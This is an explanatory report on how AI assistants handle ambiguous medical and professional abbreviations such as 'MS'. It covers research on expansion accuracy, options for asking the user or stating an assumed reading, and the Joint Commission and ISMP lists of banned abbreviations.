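# When AI assistants should ask about ambiguous professional shorthand instead of guessing

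## Why shorthand is ambiguous and what an assistant can do about it

Shorthand is any abbreviation, acronym, symbol or clipped word that people in a field write in place of the full term. Doctors, bankers and engineers all use it, and many of its forms have more than one possible meaning. Readers choose between meanings using the surrounding text and what they know of the writer, a process called disambiguation. AI assistants also disambiguate shorthand when they summarise a note or draft a letter, and a wrong choice can put the wrong disease or drug into a fluent sentence.

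Suppose a hospital doctor asks an assistant to "turn this into an instruction for the night nurse: MS unchanged, recheck in 4 h." If "MS" means mental status, the nurse should check in four hours whether the patient is awake and oriented. If it means morphine sulfate, the dose is unchanged and the nurse should check pain, sedation and breathing. If it means magnesium sulfate, which obstetric wards give to prevent seizures, the nurse should check reflexes and breathing, because too much of the drug suppresses both. Multiple sclerosis is also possible, but it changes over days or weeks and seldom needs a recheck in four hours. The other three meanings all fit the four-hour recheck, though if the note also mentioned pre-eclampsia, magnesium sulfate would be the most likely.

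### Why professionals write this way

People abbreviate to save time, to fit words into small spaces and to avoid misspelling them, according to Jayatilake and Oyibo (2023) in *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records*. Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman (2026) asked colleagues on three hospital ethics committees for acronyms they could not follow. In *No BLT*, they suggest that fluent use of a specialty's acronyms also has a social purpose, which is to signal membership of it. They add that many good physicians have no such motive and defend acronyms as protection against documentation burnout.

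Shorthand mostly works among people who share a specialty. *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives* notes that quick understanding depends more on the reader's familiarity with an acronym than on how regularly its letters match the phrase. Problems start when people outside the specialty read the text. Jayatilake and Oyibo cite a Danish study in which abbreviating a sentence saved the writer about 20 seconds but added 12 to 85 seconds for each reader, and a medical record has many readers.

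Meanings vary by specialty. An orthopaedic surgeon who writes "No BLT" wants the patient to avoid bending, lifting and twisting, but Harshe and colleagues note that others may read it as a dietary restriction, and "BLT" can also stand for bilateral lung transplantation. Meanings also vary by hospital. "AA" is Alcoholics Anonymous on one Florida hospital's approved list and acute appendectomy on a list in Idaho. Abbreviations change between languages (AIDS is SIDA in French), and staff who trained abroad bring their habits with them. Individual writers also coin their own abbreviations. When Jayatilake and Oyibo showed 46 doctors and nurses at one English hospital 20 abbreviations from patient records, nobody read "AP" as abdominal pain, the meaning its writer intended. Sixteen read it as an anterior-posterior view, a way of taking an X-ray.

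The problem is broader for a general-purpose assistant because it serves every field. In an ambulance report, "LOC" means loss of consciousness or level of consciousness. On a bank's trade desk it means letter of credit, and to a software manager it means lines of code. A paramedic never has to consider the letter of credit because the setting rules it out, but an assistant that receives only "check the LOC again before Friday" has no setting to narrow the meaning.

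### Four problems that look alike

Complaints about shorthand tend to conflate four problems that have different remedies. The central problem is that one piece of shorthand, such as "MS", can have several meanings. The surrounding text usually helps, but a reader has to follow it closely because the meaning can change within a sentence. Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues (2022), in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, give the example of a "pt with chronic lbp who failed pt", meaning a patient with chronic low back pain whom physical therapy did not help.

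Shorthand with only one meaning can still be misread. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, or ISMP (2024), an American body that collects reports of medication errors, lists "U" for units as a hazard because readers have mistaken it for a zero or a 4. If someone reads "4U" as 40, the patient gets ten times the dose. An assistant working on typed text doesn't have this problem, since the letter and the digit reach it as different characters. But scanned pages go through character recognition first, which can introduce the error, and a person may misread what the assistant writes. An assistant that copies "4U" into an order therefore passes on the hazard even if it interpreted the abbreviation correctly. Dictation produces a related error. In *Automatic word sense disambiguation of acronyms and abbreviations in clinical texts*, a doctoral dissertation based largely on dictated hospital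 notes, Moon (2012) recorded 335 misused acronyms, such as "AVM" where the text should have had "avium", part of the name of a bacterium.

Other shorthand is so local that a model has never encountered it. Moon found "FUTS" in notes from hospitals around Minneapolis, where it means Fairview University Transitional Services. General medical knowledge would not reveal that. Harshe and colleagues list two acronyms, "WOALS" and "AVCOOBTC", whose meaning they give as unknown. A model that lacks the right reading may supply a familiar one instead. Harshe and colleagues cite an AI scribe, software that drafts notes from a consultation, which turned "Sciton BBL", a light treatment for facial skin, into "Sciton Brazilian Butt Lift". Nobody could tell from the note whether the scribe's model had never encountered the right reading or had only ranked it lower.

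Rajkomar and colleagues counted 180 medical abbreviations that are also ordinary words, including "us" for ultrasound. "IT" can mean intrathecal, an injection into the fluid around the spinal cord, but it looks like a pronoun in a hurried lower-case note. Software that mistakes such an abbreviation for an ordinary word won't give a warning or ask what it means. Text-based assistants routinely face this problem, along with abbreviations that have several meanings and unfamiliar local shorthand.

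### How much shorthand is ambiguous

*A sense inventory for clinical abbreviations and acronyms* (2014), by Moon and colleagues at the University of Minnesota, covers 440 of the most frequent abbreviations in 352,267 dictated notes. Annotators read 500 random instances of each and identified 949 senses, an average of just over two per abbreviation. In an earlier version of the count, in Moon's dissertation, 276 of the 440 had only one sense, which leaves 673 senses among the other 164, or about four each. For 83% of the 440, one sense accounted for more than 95% of the instances. A program that always picked the most common meaning would therefore do well on most abbreviations, but it would misread every instance of a rarer one.

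Catalogues give larger numbers. *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* (Grossman Liu, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) merged eight existing lists into one with 104,057 abbreviations and 170,426 senses. It lists more than one sense for 23% of the abbreviations and 142 senses for "PA", from physician assistant to Pennsylvania. A catalogue collects senses from many places, whereas Moon's annotators counted senses that appeared in one region's notes, and 500 samples can miss a rare sense.

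For an assistant, the more useful figure is how much ambiguity remains in context. In *Diagnosis decoded*, a study of discharge summaries from 112 German hospitals, two physicians sorted the 151 most common abbreviations. They judged 45.7% clear on their own, 47.7% clear in context, 5.3% ambiguous or inappropriate, and 1.3% unknown. These figures may understate the ambiguity because the sorting left out the rarer abbreviations, which made up most of the 1,156 the study found and are probably harder. In Jayatilake and Oyibo's test, which was hard by design, volunteers gave the intended meaning only 32% of the time. The volunteers saw no context, and the organisers had picked abbreviations that at least one of them did not know.

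Readers can misinterpret abbreviations even in context. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* describes a 2015 study in which general practitioners in Sydney interpreted six common abbreviations as they appeared in hospital letters, and up to 47% got them wrong. The Sydney doctors had to supply the meaning, which is closer to what an assistant does than the German physicians' task of judging whether a term was understandable.

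### Five responses

An assistant that meets an ambiguous term can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | On the doctor's request |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | Acts on one reading without saying that another was possible | "Mental status unchanged. Recheck in 4 hours." |
| Stated reading | Acts on one reading and says which it assumed | The same instruction, plus "I took MS to mean mental status." |
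| List of readings | Sets out several readings and leaves the choice to the user | One version each for mental status, morphine sulfate and magnesium sulfate |
| Leaving the term as written | Copies the shorthand without expanding it | "MS unchanged. Recheck in 4 hours." |
| Clarifying question | Asks which reading the user means before acting | "Is MS mental status, morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate here?" |

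The doctor could catch a wrong guess if she reread the line, but nothing prompts her to. The night nurse sees only the finished line and cannot know that the original said "MS". *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases from 63 psychiatric notes that a model rewrote for patients. In one, "n3", a package size, became "three times a day", and a patient reading the new version would have had no reason to doubt it. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, and a current one may well handle "n3" correctly.

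Leaving the term as written is a form of abstention, which means declining to expand a term, whether or not the assistant asks about it. This adds no error, and it works if the next reader knows the shorthand, but here it leaves the nurse with the same ambiguity the assistant faced. A clarifying question would settle the meaning if the doctor is still at the keyboard, though it would interrupt them. An assistant can also combine these responses by drafting the instruction, stating which meaning it assumed, and asking for confirmation in the same reply.

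### Confidence and its sources

To choose among these responses, an assistant has to estimate how likely a reading is to be right. It is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it is 90% confident in each of 100 readings, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are, it is overconfident.

A program can be well calibrated and still often be wrong. Among Moon's 500 instances of "CVA", 278 meant cerebrovascular accident, a stroke, and 222 meant costovertebral angle, the spot on the back where doctors tap to test for kidney pain. A program that ignored the text and always answered "stroke, 56% confident" would be almost perfectly calibrated on those notes and wrong in 222 of them. Readers could at least see that its answers were uncertain, which they couldn't if it made the same errors while reporting 99% confidence.

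Low confidence can come from the text or from the model. Input ambiguity means the text allows several readings, and only more context or an answer from the user can resolve it. Moon's annotators saw 12 words on either side of each abbreviation. In 105 of the 500 instances of "MP", they could not tell whether it meant the joints at the base of the toes (metatarsophalangeal) or the fingers (metacarpophalangeal). More medical training would not have helped them, though the rest of the note might have.

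Knowledge uncertainty arises when the model lacks information. "FUTS" had the same meaning in all 500 of its instances, so it was unambiguous, but a model that had never seen the name could not expand it. Asking may not solve this. A doctor could spell out the name, but the model would still lack information about which patients the unit takes. A patient reading her own record might not know the name either.

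The same abbreviation can fall under either heading, depending on who reads it. "FSH" meant follicle-stimulating hormone in 265 of Moon's instances and Fairview Southdale Hospital in 231. For a local nurse who knows both meanings, this is input ambiguity. A model whose training data never mentioned the hospital may produce only the hormone reading and report high confidence in it.

### The competing views

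There are four competing views on what the assistant should do by default. One is that it should expand shorthand from context and continue with the task, since models already do this about as well as physicians in tests such as Rajkomar and colleagues'. Medication-safety bodies hold that people should not use error-prone shorthand in the first place, and that an uncertain reader must check with whoever wrote it, as ISMP requires. Supporters of selective clarification think the assistant should ask only when a question is likely to be worth the interruption, which for the night nurse's instruction depends on whether the readings lead to different checks. The fourth view is that the assistant should continue with the task but make the uncertainty visible by stating its reading, listing several or keeping the original term.

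Much of this disagreement turns on four questions of fact:

- How often does misread shorthand harm patients, once pharmacists and other later checks have caught some of the errors? The rarer the harm, the better the case for expanding and moving on.
- How far do accuracy scores on test sets predict errors on real notes, with their local forms and dictation mistakes?
- Can models tell when they are unsure of a reading? Selective clarification depends on it, because an assistant that sees only one reading of "FSH" will never ask.
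- Do models ask when they should, and what do their questions cost in time and gain in accuracy?

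## Expanding shorthand from context

Competent readers understand most shorthand easily. Two physicians who sorted common abbreviations from German discharge summaries judged 93% of them clear, either on their own or in context. A nurse who reads "BP 120/80" as blood pressure is technically guessing, but she doesn't need to phone the doctor to check. People who favour expanding from context think an assistant should likewise work out the meaning from the sentence, write the full words and continue with the letter or summary.

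Asking about every abbreviation would be impractical. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025), Hier, Carrithers and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic, and it expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note. Asking about each would mean about sixteen questions before the doctor saw any output, many of them about terms like "BP". The assistant also often has nobody to ask. The doctor who wrote a note five years ago may have left the hospital, and a patient who opens her own record can't say what "MS" means, because that is what she wants to find out. Rajkomar and colleagues similarly point out that telling clinicians to avoid shorthand doesn't help with the notes they have already written.

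Full words also help readers. *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension* (Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 60 heart-failure patients at three American hospitals. Half read clinical text containing ten common abbreviations, and the other half read the same terms in full. Comprehension was 62% with the abbreviations and 95% with the full terms. Although all the patients had heart failure, only 20% of those who saw "HF" understood it, compared with everyone who saw "heart failure". Similarly, 23% understood "HTN" and 97% understood "hypertension". Expansion helped less when the full term was itself obscure. For example, 37% understood "MI" and 53% understood "myocardial infarction". Every expansion in the trial was correct, so the trial could not measure the harm a wrong expansion might do.

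### Google's 2022 system

The fullest demonstration of automatic expansion is the system Rajkomar and colleagues built at Google in 2022. It used T5, a family of language models that turn one text into another. A hospital starting today would more likely use a general-purpose assistant, but the work shows in detail how expansion can succeed and what the scores measure.

To train such a model, developers need many notes in both abbreviated and full form, and no such collection exists. Reverse substitution creates one. A program finds sentences that contain a full term, replaces the term with its abbreviation and keeps the original as the right answer. *Training without training data* (Skreta, Arbabi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of replacing "intravenous fluid" with "ivf". The paper also describes a weakness of the method. MIMIC-III, a large research collection of notes from a Boston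 hospital, contains "intravenous fluid" 3,132 times but never contains "in vitro fertilization", the other reading of "ivf", so a model trained on those notes would learn that "ivf" never refers to fertility treatment.

Google's team applied the method to health-related web pages, which also avoided the need for private records. They split the pages into snippets of one to three sentences and replaced terms using a dictionary of 3,758 abbreviations and 5,794 abbreviation–meaning pairs. "Patients with atrial fibrillation can have chest pain" became "pts with af can have cp". Some terms are also far more common than others on the web. For example, "patient" appears much more often than "posterior tibialis", and both shorten to "pt". To limit the number of examples with common terms, the program kept a snippet with probability 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* was the number of times it had already replaced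 the term in its share of the pages. The probability was 100% for a term's first replacement and 1% for its hundredth. If a snippet contained several terms, the program used the highest of their probabilities. This method, which the team called web-scale reverse substitution, produced about five million training examples. A small share of them had nothing replaced, so that the model would also learn to leave ordinary text alone.

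Earlier systems usually had one component to find abbreviations and a separate model for each abbreviation to choose its meaning. Google's model took in a whole snippet and wrote it out in full, finding and expanding all the abbreviations together, so the meaning of one could help determine the meaning of another. For example, "failed pt" is unclear alone, but "pt" probably means physical therapy if "lbp" in the same snippet means low back pain. The model also handled abbreviations that double as English words. The snippets that clinicians wrote for the study contained 550 instances of such words, of which 38 were abbreviations. The model expanded all 38 correctly and left 508 of the other 512 unchanged. The four it changed, such as "per" to "by", kept their meaning.

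Larger versions of the model chose meanings more accurately but left more abbreviations unexpanded. Rajkomar and colleagues suspected that the training data caused this. About half of the web snippets contained abbreviations that were already on the original pages, and these stayed abbreviated in the answers the model was trained to produce, so it may have learned that expansion was often optional.

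Their remedy, elicitive inference, gets the trained model to expand more shorthand. The system feeds the model's output back in as new input until the text stops changing. It then checks the model's second most likely output, which would change the text. If that output's likelihood is above a fixed threshold, the system accepts the change and repeats the process; otherwise it stops. For example, the model might turn "pt w cp" into "patient w chest pain" and then leave it unchanged. If the second most likely output is "patient with chest pain" and its likelihood is above the threshold, the system accepts it. Lowering the threshold produces more expansions, including ones the model rates as less likely.

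### How accurate it was

Rajkomar and colleagues used four main measures:

- Detection recall is the share of abbreviations that the model tries to expand.
- Detection precision is the share of the model's expansions that it made on real abbreviations and not on ordinary words. It was 99.3% on the snippets written for the study, the only test set on which the team could measure it reliably.
- Expansion accuracy is the share of those attempts that give the right meaning.
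- Total accuracy is the share of all abbreviations that the model both detects and expands correctly. It equals detection recall multiplied by expansion accuracy.

If a text has 100 abbreviations and a model expands 95 of them, 90 correctly, its detection recall is 95%, its expansion accuracy is 94.7% and its total accuracy is 90%.

The team tested the largest model, with 80 billion parameters, on four sets of snippets. Clinicians wrote the 302 snippets in the first set for the study. The second set had 21,514 snippets from the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), a widely used public set of labelled snippets from Minnesota hospital notes. The team made the other two sets by applying reverse substitution to MIMIC-III and i2b2, a collection of records from two other Boston hospitals. They counted an abbreviation as ambiguous if it had more than one valid expansion.

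| Test set | Detection recall | Expansion accuracy, ambiguous terms | Expansion accuracy, unambiguous terms | Total accuracy, ambiguous terms | Total accuracy, unambiguous terms | Total accuracy, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the study | 99.1% | 97.1% | 100% | 96.1% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| CASI | 96.8% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 92.1% |
| MIMIC-III | 99.5% | 94.4% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 98.5% | 95.7% |
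| i2b2 | 99.7% | 95.4% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 96.5% |

The model was almost always right about terms with one meaning. With ambiguous terms, it gave a wrong meaning in 3% to 6% of attempts. These rates may be slightly too high, because the scoring on three of the sets could mark a correct expansion as wrong if it was worded differently. Reverse substitution did not seem to make the task artificially easy. In each of the two Boston collections, a physician checked 154 expansions of abbreviations that the original writers had used, and found 147 correct in one collection and 150 in the other.

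At an error rate of 4% per term, a note with sixteen expansions, as in the neurology clinic, would contain about 0.6 wrong terms on average. This figure is rough because the Boston test sets gave rare abbreviations more weight than ordinary notes do. Such scores also may not hold on full notes or with newer models.

The system's most impressive example is a sentence about a 45-year-old woman in which "ms" has five meanings: the title Ms, multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate, musculoskeletal and mental status. The model left the title alone and expanded the other four correctly. Each "ms" has a strong clue nearby. The patient "was given" one, which suggests a drug. Another comes just before "pain", and another follows "altered". The night nurse's instruction, "MS unchanged, recheck in 4 h", has no such clue, because "unchanged" could equally describe a morphine dose or the patient's mental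 status.

General-purpose models can do much of this without special training. In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a snippet of text and told it to expand one abbreviation in it. The prompt included no examples or answer options, but a short program then matched the model's answer to the closest option on a list. The model scored 86% on a subset of CASI with 41 acronyms. A smaller model trained on GPT-3's answers scored 90% on the same subset and 78% on MIMIC-III.

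Always picking the most common meaning would have scored 79% on the CASI subset, so reading the context gained GPT-3 only seven points. The gain was much larger on a measure that weights rare and common meanings equally, where GPT-3 scored 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.28 for always picking the most common meaning. Agrawal and colleagues caution that CASI is public and may have been in GPT-3's training data.

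### What the comparison with physicians measured

Rajkomar and colleagues also compared their model with people. They gave 30 of the snippets written for the study, each with at least three abbreviations, to four groups of three people. Two groups were laypeople, all engineers who worked in health, and one of these groups could search Google for up to two minutes per snippet. The other two groups were medical students and physicians certified in internal medicine. The researchers did not let either group look anything up, to imitate a busy ward.

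| Group | Detection recall | Expansion accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 34.9% | 82.8% | 28.6% |
| Laypeople with Google | 82.9% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
| Medical students | 91.3% | 97.1% | 88.7% |
| Physicians | 92.4% | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Google's model | 98.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% |

The model's total accuracy was almost nine points higher than the physicians'. But the researchers had told everyone to expand an abbreviation only if they were reasonably confident of it, and total accuracy counts an unexpanded abbreviation as a failure. A person who expands 90 of 100 abbreviations correctly and leaves the ten she is unsure of has a total accuracy of 90%. So does a person who expands all 100 and gets ten wrong, but the second person has put ten false statements into the note.

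About two thirds of the gap between the physicians and the model comes from detection recall, meaning that the physicians expanded fewer terms. Some of the terms they left were unambiguous, such as "cm", which they did not expand to "centimeter" because they use "cm" at work. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that a patient who depends on translation software may need the full word, since such software handles abbreviations badly. That is a fair reason to expand "cm", but not to guess at a term whose meaning is in doubt. Total accuracy also counted the model as wrong for leaving the "PM" alone in drug brand names such as Tylenol PM, of which CASI contains 541 instances. If those counted as correct, the model's detection recall on CASI would rise from 96.8% to 99.1%.

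The rest of the gap is a real advantage for the model in choosing meanings, 99.2% to 96.0%, though it rests on three physicians and 30 snippets. The test also favoured the model because the clinicians who wrote the snippets used abbreviations drawn at random from the dictionary that had generated its training data, so it had been trained on most of the terms. The physicians had only their own experience to draw on, and Rajkomar and colleagues accept that specialists might do better with abbreviations from their own fields.

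They concede that they do not know what clinical effect the model's errors would have. They also say it is unclear whether expanding rare abbreviations with some errors is better than leaving them alone, and they knew of no set of notes with enough rare diseases to measure the error rate. Leaving a term as written may therefore be a reasonable policy, even though it lowers total accuracy.

### Fetching more context

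Hier and colleagues admit that a model cannot resolve an abbreviation when the context is unclear or incomplete. Advocates of expansion can answer that the assistant can often fill in missing context itself. Before asking the doctor, it can read the whole note, check which department wrote it, consult a local glossary or search the web.

Some abbreviations can't be expanded reliably without the rest of the note. Skreta and colleagues give the example "the patient underwent rt to treat the condition", where "rt" could be radiation therapy or respiratory therapy and the other words don't settle which. When they gave their model a summary of all the words in the note alongside the few around the abbreviation, its accuracy on CASI rose from 70.5% to 76.0%. Their model was a small network by today's standards, and a current assistant can read the entire note directly if the user supplies it.

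A term's location in a note also helps show what it means. Adams, Ketenci and colleagues (2020), in *Zero-Shot Clinical Acronym Expansion via Latent Meaning Cells*, used section headings because "Ca" is likely to mean calcium under Medications and cancer under Past Medical History. Adding the headings to one of their comparison models raised its accuracy from 57% to 65% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 70% on CASI. But headings depend heavily on local habit. A program that used only the heading scored 85% on MIMIC-III, which it had learned from, and below 50% on notes from Minnesota and New York.

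*Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Seoul National University Hospital that combines several of these sources. It matches doctors' free-text entries to SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary that gives each clinical concept a code. The entries had a median length of two words and mixed Korean and English. Each was labeled with the department and one of nine categories, such as "medication" or "symptom". An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo translates any Korean and then expands the abbreviations. With a cardiology label, for instance, it expands "PCI" to percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. If the labels don't settle the meaning, the agent searches the web. It keeps the original abbreviation in brackets after the full term, then retrieves the 20 closest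 SNOMED CT concepts.

One entry was "ESKD on NIPD". In a kidney clinic, "NIPD" means a form of overnight dialysis, and in obstetrics it can mean non-invasive prenatal diagnosis. The entry's category, "test", would on its own fit the prenatal meaning at least as well, but "ESKD" (end-stage kidney disease) points to dialysis. The agent expanded both terms and retrieved both correct concepts.

The agent's top-ranked concept was correct for 70.1% of the 2,261 entries. Three professional coders given the same labels got their first concept right 83.7% of the time without the agent and 86.8% of the time when they could see its candidates. Their average time per entry fell from 1.57 minutes to 0.72, which includes about 11 seconds for the agent to run. The time saving is less certain than the accuracy figures, because the coders reported their own times for the unaided round and always did that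 round first.

These results are mixed for an assistant deciding whether to guess. Fetching context took little effort and interrupted nobody, but the agent working alone still did much worse than the coders, and the best results came when a person chose from its candidates. It is also unclear how much of the shortfall came from misread shorthand, because Lee and colleagues did not test expansion separately from translation and retrieval. They report that the hardest abbreviations were lower-case ones that look like English words, such as "bid" (twice a day). GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and a current one might do better with the same labels.

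Glossaries work well where a field maintains an official one. *Telco-oRAG* (Bornea, Ayed and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system for mobile-network standards, which are full of abbreviations like "PRACH" (physical random access channel). The system looks up each abbreviation in the standards body's own vocabulary and adds the full term to the question before searching for relevant documents, because an unexplained abbreviation tends to bring back the wrong passages. The whole system, which also searches the web, did 10.6% better than the baselines on questions about terminology. Such a glossary helps most when each abbreviation has a single entry, since the assistant would still have to choose between two.

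The definition also has to come from the right source. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on questions about terms that a particular document or community defines in its own way. The terms were mostly ordinary words, but local shorthand poses a similar problem. On 761 questions about two invented workplaces, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 70% without the definitions and 97% with them. When it wrote its own definitions from general knowledge, it scored only 71%, because it corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. An assistant at a Minneapolis hospital could make a similar mistake if it looked up "FSH" in a general medical dictionary, where it would find only the hormone. A local list of abbreviations would also show Fairview Southdale Hospital.

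Finding the local source is harder than using it. In Wu and Xiao's tests on real commercial contracts, automatic search found the definition the model needed in only 29% to 44% of cases. Even supplying the definition directly fixed only about half of the errors.

More context can also make a term less clear. Lee and colleagues note that the wider record "can both resolve and introduce ambiguity", as it could with the night nurse's "MS". If the assistant can open the chart and finds that the patient is on a general ward, takes morphine and has never received magnesium, it can rule out magnesium sulfate. But if the patient has pre-eclampsia and has just had a caesarean section, the chart may list both morphine and magnesium sulfate, and the nurses will also be checking her mental status. All three readings are then still possible, even though the assistant has read everything available.

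## Banning ambiguous shorthand and querying the writer

When "MS" in a chart could mean three things, patient-safety bodies say to ask the doctor who wrote it. They would also say the doctor shouldn't have written "MS". The writer can spell out the term in a second or two, but every later reader has to work out what it means and may get it wrong. Hospitals should therefore ban the riskiest shorthand, and readers should ask the writer about any other unclear term.

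### How the ban came about

The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits hospitals in the United States, turned this view into a requirement. In 2001 it issued an alert about medical abbreviations, which ISMP and other organisations had been warning about for more than 25 years, according to *Medication errors related to poor communications* (2002). A year later, its board approved a safety goal requiring every accredited organisation to draw up a list of abbreviations not to use, according to the Joint Commission's *Facts About the “Do Not Use” List/Prohibited Abbreviations*. The Commission then named nine entries that each list had to include from January 2004, and these became the official "Do Not Use" list.

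The Commission at first planned a broader rule. *ED Accreditation Update* (2004) reported that inspectors would check only handwritten documents during 2004 and all documents after that. In November 2004 the Commission held a summit with more than 70 professional societies and interest groups, and afterwards it narrowed the rule to orders and other medication-related documents. Relias Media's *Joint Commission revises medication safety goals* reported that the Commission also dropped a requirement that each hospital add three abbreviations of its own, because participants saw no value in making additions compulsory. More than 80% of those who commented on the summit's conclusions supported a list, but the Joint Commission's *"Do Not Use" List* notes that they were less keen on making it longer. The Commission's representative Croteau said in *SDS Accreditation Update*, "We would prefer that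 no abbreviations be used."

### The nine banned forms

The Joint Commission's *Facts about the Official “Do Not Use” List* gives a reason and a replacement for each form.

| Banned form | What can go wrong | Write instead |
|---|---|---|
| U | Readers mistake it for 0, 4 or "cc" | unit |
| IU | Readers mistake it for "IV" (intravenous) or 10 | International Unit |
| QD (daily) and QOD (every other day) | Readers mistake one for the other | daily; every other day |
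| Trailing zero, as in 1.0 mg | A reader who misses the decimal point sees 10 mg | 1 mg |
| No leading zero, as in .5 mg | A reader who misses the decimal point sees 5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| MS | It can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate | the drug's full name |
| MSO4 and MgSO4 | Readers confuse one with the other | morphine sulfate; magnesium sulfate |

Most of these are risky because they are easy to misread, which causes little trouble for software processing typed text. "MS" is the exception, because it has more than one meaning even when it is legible.

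The stated reason for banning "MS" concerns only confusion between morphine and magnesium. The rule covers orders and medication-related documents, so a doctor who writes "MS" for mental status in an ordinary progress note may not break it. The list therefore does much more to prevent confusion between the two drugs than to prevent a reader from mistaking either one for a mental state or a disease.

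### ISMP's longer list

ISMP keeps a much longer list, which it last revised in 2024 and which draws on medication errors that people have reported to it. It includes many more terms that remain ambiguous in print:

| Shorthand | Intended meaning | What readers took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| D/C | Discharge | Discontinue, so that the patient's drugs stopped too early |
| OD | Once daily | Right eye, so that a liquid meant for swallowing went into the eye |
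| SSRI | Sliding scale regular insulin | A type of antidepressant |
| Levo | Levofloxacin, an antibiotic | Levophed, a drug that raises blood pressure |
| M | Million or thousand | The other of the two |
| TAC | Triamcinolone, a steroid, or tacrolimus, which suppresses the immune system | The other of the two, an anaesthetic mixture or a chemotherapy combination |

ISMP's list also applies more widely than the Joint Commission's, which for years exempted preprogrammed electronic systems, though not free text that staff typed into a computer. ISMP applies its list to speech, handwriting and electronic text, including internal messages, drug labels, order-entry screens and infusion pump displays. It marks the entries that matter mostly in handwriting, such as "QD" and "cc". None of the drug-name abbreviations has that mark, because an abbreviation like "Levo" is just as ambiguous when typed.

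Even ISMP accepts some shorthand. It recommends "mcg" for microgram and "mL" for millilitre, and concedes that a hospital is very unlikely to forbid every abbreviation. It says a writer should define any uncommon or ambiguous abbreviation, and a reader who is uncertain about one must clarify it with the person who used it.

### What changed in January 2026

The Joint Commission moved the ban into its information-management standard IM.02.02.01 in 2010. Element 2 required hospitals to use standardised terminology and abbreviations, and element 3 required them to follow the list of prohibited forms. Element 3 eventually covered electronic as well as handwritten medication documents.

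The Joint Commission's *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025) shows that element 2 moved to IM.13.01.01, with its wording unchanged, in the hospital standards that took effect in January 2026. It marks element 3 as deleted, with the explanation "Replaced with more direct EP(s) or moved to guidance within SPG", but names no new element to replace the list. "EP" means element of performance, and "SPG" is the Survey Process Guide, which OR Manager's *Editor's Note* describes as a resource for both inspectors and hospitals.

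The ban is therefore no longer a separate numbered requirement, but the general duty to standardise abbreviations remains. Many unrelated elements received the same label in the same revision, and Joint Commission Resources (2025) presents these changes as a way to reduce the burden on hospitals and follow federal conditions more closely. They are not evidence that the Commission now considers "MS" safe. Hospitals can keep the nine forms on their own lists, and ISMP still says that nobody should use them.

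### Whether hospitals complied

Compliance with the ban was poor in its early years, though the figures conflict. *Abbreviations formally linked to medication errors* reported that compliance fell from 75.2% in 2004 to 64.2% in 2006. Luigi Brunetti, a pharmacist who studied error reports from those years, suggested there that reduced reporting might explain the fall. *Are nurses still using 'do-not-use' abbreviations?* (2005), however, put compliance at 85%, while *Unapproved abbreviations most problematic patient safety goal* gave a non-compliance rate of 43.3% for 2005. *Abbreviations* (2008) reported that about 22% of organisations failed in 2006, which would mean compliance had risen slightly since 2004.

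These figures probably measure different things, and the test changed. During 2004 a hospital could pass if it used banned forms less than 10% of the time, had a plan to eliminate them, and could show that staff had confirmed the meaning in writing before carrying out an order that contained one. By 2005, confirming the meaning afterwards no longer excused the violation. A stricter test could lower the pass rate even if doctors wrote as before. The figures also count organisations that failed an inspection, not the share of orders that contained a banned form. The decline is uncertain, but hospitals failed this goal unusually often in all the accounts. A later Joint Commission report found some improvement, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Improving America's Hospitals*.

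Most violations in 2005 involved "QD" and "MS". Sonja Nisson, a Joint Commission inspector, said that experienced staff had more trouble than new ones, and that old printed forms kept resurfacing after hospitals had corrected them. Kevin Tabb of Stanford's hospital complained in 2008 that new graduates also arrived with the habit because their schools still taught the banned abbreviations.

Software solved part of the problem. Tabb said that Stanford's orders had few unapproved abbreviations because doctors had entered orders electronically for years, and that nurses complied better once they used templates that did not allow the banned forms. Free text, which AI assistants mostly work with, is harder to control. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites an audit at Royal Melbourne Hospital that found 137,997 abbreviations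 in 2,336 discharge letters, or about 59 per letter, and roughly a third of them were not standardised.

### Making writers correct themselves

Myers, Gojraty and colleagues tested whether software could change how doctors write. They randomly assigned 59 interns at a university hospital to three groups. In the forced-correction group, an alert stopped interns from saving or printing a computerised note until they had replaced each banned abbreviation with the full term. In the auto-correction group, the software pointed out the abbreviation and replaced it for them. The control group received no alerts. The researchers then checked the interns' handwritten admission notes, which the software could not correct, and calculated how often interns used a banned abbreviation when they had the opportunity.

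All three groups used fewer banned abbreviations over time. The forced-correction group improved more than the control group (p = 0.02) and more than the auto-correction group (p < 0.01). Auto-correction did no better than having no alerts (p = 0.34). Myers suggested in Medical Xpress' *Enhancing medication safety with computerized alerts* (2011) that interns who had to correct the abbreviations themselves may have remembered the banned forms better.

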